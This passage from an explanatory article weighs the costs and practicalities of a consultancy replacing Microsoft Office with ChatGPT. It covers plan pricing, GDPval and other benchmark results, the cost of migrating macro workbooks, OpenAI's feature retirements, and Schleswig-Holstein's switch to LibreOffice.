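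Usage can add to the bill. OpenAI warns that large workbooks and edits with many steps use more of a plan's allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the company pays for further use with credits. A Premium seat costs more, but OpenAI increased that seat's allowance for Work in October. OpenAI also sells Business customers a Codex seat with no monthly fee, but it doesn't include access to the ChatGPT workspace, so a company can't use it to get Space cheaply.

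Companies that need to keep records also pay more for Microsoft's and Google's products. Google's archive for email and files, Vault, comes with Business Plus but not Business Standard. Microsoft includes more extensive retention tools in Business Premium. Business Plus and Business Premium each cost $22 per person per month, or $1,100 a month for 50 people. OpenAI negotiates the price of Enterprise with each customer, so there is no list price to compare.

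If a company keeps Office and an hour of an employee's time costs $40, ChatGPT at $20 a month would pay for itself by saving that employee 30 minutes a month, after subtracting time spent on corrections. A company that replaces Office also has to count everything its employees can no longer do.

### What tests of professional work can show

OpenAI published a test called GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI does the kind of work people are paid for. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Many tasks come with reference files and require a finished product, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a workbook.

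Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons in which they rated the AI's work as good as or better than the expert's.

| Model | When its score came out | Better than or as good as the expert's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
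| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

OpenAI has released several stronger models since March, including the GPT-6 family, so these scores probably understate what ChatGPT Work could do in December.

When it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI also reported two results closer to the consultancy's work. On OpenAI's own test of spreadsheet models that a junior investment banker might build, GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3%, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. Human raters also preferred GPT-5.4's presentations 68% of the time when comparing them with GPT-5.2's. That comparison shows improvement, but not how often a client would accept a deck without changes.

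Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, many of them in design, architecture or video. The best agent produced work that a client would reasonably accept in 2.5% of them. That figure is much too old to describe current agents, but it came out within weeks of Claude's 47.6% on GDPval. Together, the two results suggest that an AI system could do well on reports and spreadsheets while failing at most larger projects.

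The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a successor of sorts to GDPval. It uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public and gives every model the same tools. Another AI model then chooses the better of two results, and the firm turns these choices into a ranking. Automated judging makes it practical to test each new model soon after release, but the ranking only compares models with one another, so the consultancy cannot use it to determine how often a model's work matches a professional's.

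If the 83% score applied to the consultancy's 40 monthly reports, experts would rate about seven of them as worse than a professional's version (40 × 0.17 = 6.8). The consultancy couldn't tell from the score which seven were worse, or whether the fault was a clumsy chart or a wrong estimate of a factory's energy use. Someone would have to read all 40 and would need an editor to correct the weak ones.

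GDPval also gives the AI one complete request and judges the first result, whereas clients tend to send information and requests a few at a time. A factory owner may send a missing electricity bill after the first draft, ask for a different comparison after the second, and then want the original table back. A word processor is useful largely because people can make such changes quickly and see what they have done.

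Much of the finished work in GDPval consists of Office files, so a model that scores well on it is good at making Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Using such a model may increase the number of files a company keeps in Microsoft's formats.

Even without replacing Office, ChatGPT could reduce what the company pays Microsoft. If ChatGPT did most of the drafting, perhaps only 12 employees would need the full desktop applications, and the other 38 could manage with Business Basic. The Microsoft bill would then fall from $700 to $434 (12 × $14 + 38 × $7).

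### The cost of leaving

The consultancy's old files are the easiest part of a move. It could leave thousands of finished reports in Word format and convert one only when somebody needs it again. For occasional reading, the consultancy would need only a few Office licences or a free program such as LibreOffice.

Workbooks that people use every day are more difficult. The consultancy might have 20 with macros, including one that imports meter readings and calculates savings. In *ChatGPT is now inside your spreadsheet*, the blogger deborahbutler869841 listed features that the early beta of ChatGPT's Excel add-in did not support, including macros in Microsoft's VBA language, Power Query for importing data, and pivot features for summarising large tables. The blogger also had to log out and reinstall the add-in several times before it worked. That version is now out of date, but OpenAI's warning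 about macros still applies.

ChatGPT could help with the move by explaining an old macro and rewriting it for Google Sheets or as a separate program. An engineer would still have to run both versions on past readings and compare the results, because few people may remember why the original excludes certain data, such as readings from the second week of August.

A rough estimate of the cost would allow four hours for each of the 20 workbooks and four hours of training for each employee:

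- Workbooks: 20 × 4 = 80 hours
- Training: 50 × 4 = 200 hours
- Total at $40 an hour: 280 × $40 = $11,200

Suppose the company already pays $1,700 a month for Microsoft 365 and ChatGPT together. If it moved to ChatGPT with Business Basic for email, it would pay $1,350 and save $350 a month. It would recover the $11,200 cost in 32 months, not counting any problems with client files. If the company had only Microsoft 365 to begin with, the move would save nothing, so it could not recover the cost.

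Another drawback is that the company would depend on OpenAI, which can retire features the company uses. Many companies built custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced plans to retire them for affected Enterprise customers on 11 December, or on 11 February 2027 for those with an approved delay. It offered a way to move them to plugins. If the consultancy used a custom GPT to check reports against its house style, it would have had three months to move it, test the new version and tell everyone where to find it. OpenAI has also retired group chats and its Atlas browser.

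Microsoft also withdraws products, and set October 2026 as the end of support for Publisher, its program for designing brochures and newsletters. But other companies' programs can open Word and Excel files, so a customer can switch to one of them if Microsoft changes its prices or plans. A company with hundreds of self-updating pages in Space would find it harder to leave, because no other product can open them directly.

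### Who has switched

No company appears to have announced that it replaced Office with ChatGPT. This is unsurprising, since Slides is less than two months old and ChatGPT still has no spreadsheet editor. Altman Solon found that customers are less loyal to their office suites than expected, which suggests some would consider switching, but it doesn't show that they would switch.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a better guide to what leaving Office involves, although it moved to LibreOffice, not an AI product. In December 2025 its government said that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence costs in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million. LibreOffice has a spreadsheet program, works offline and opens Office files. Even so, the remaining workplaces needed Word or Excel because their specialist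 software depended on those programs.
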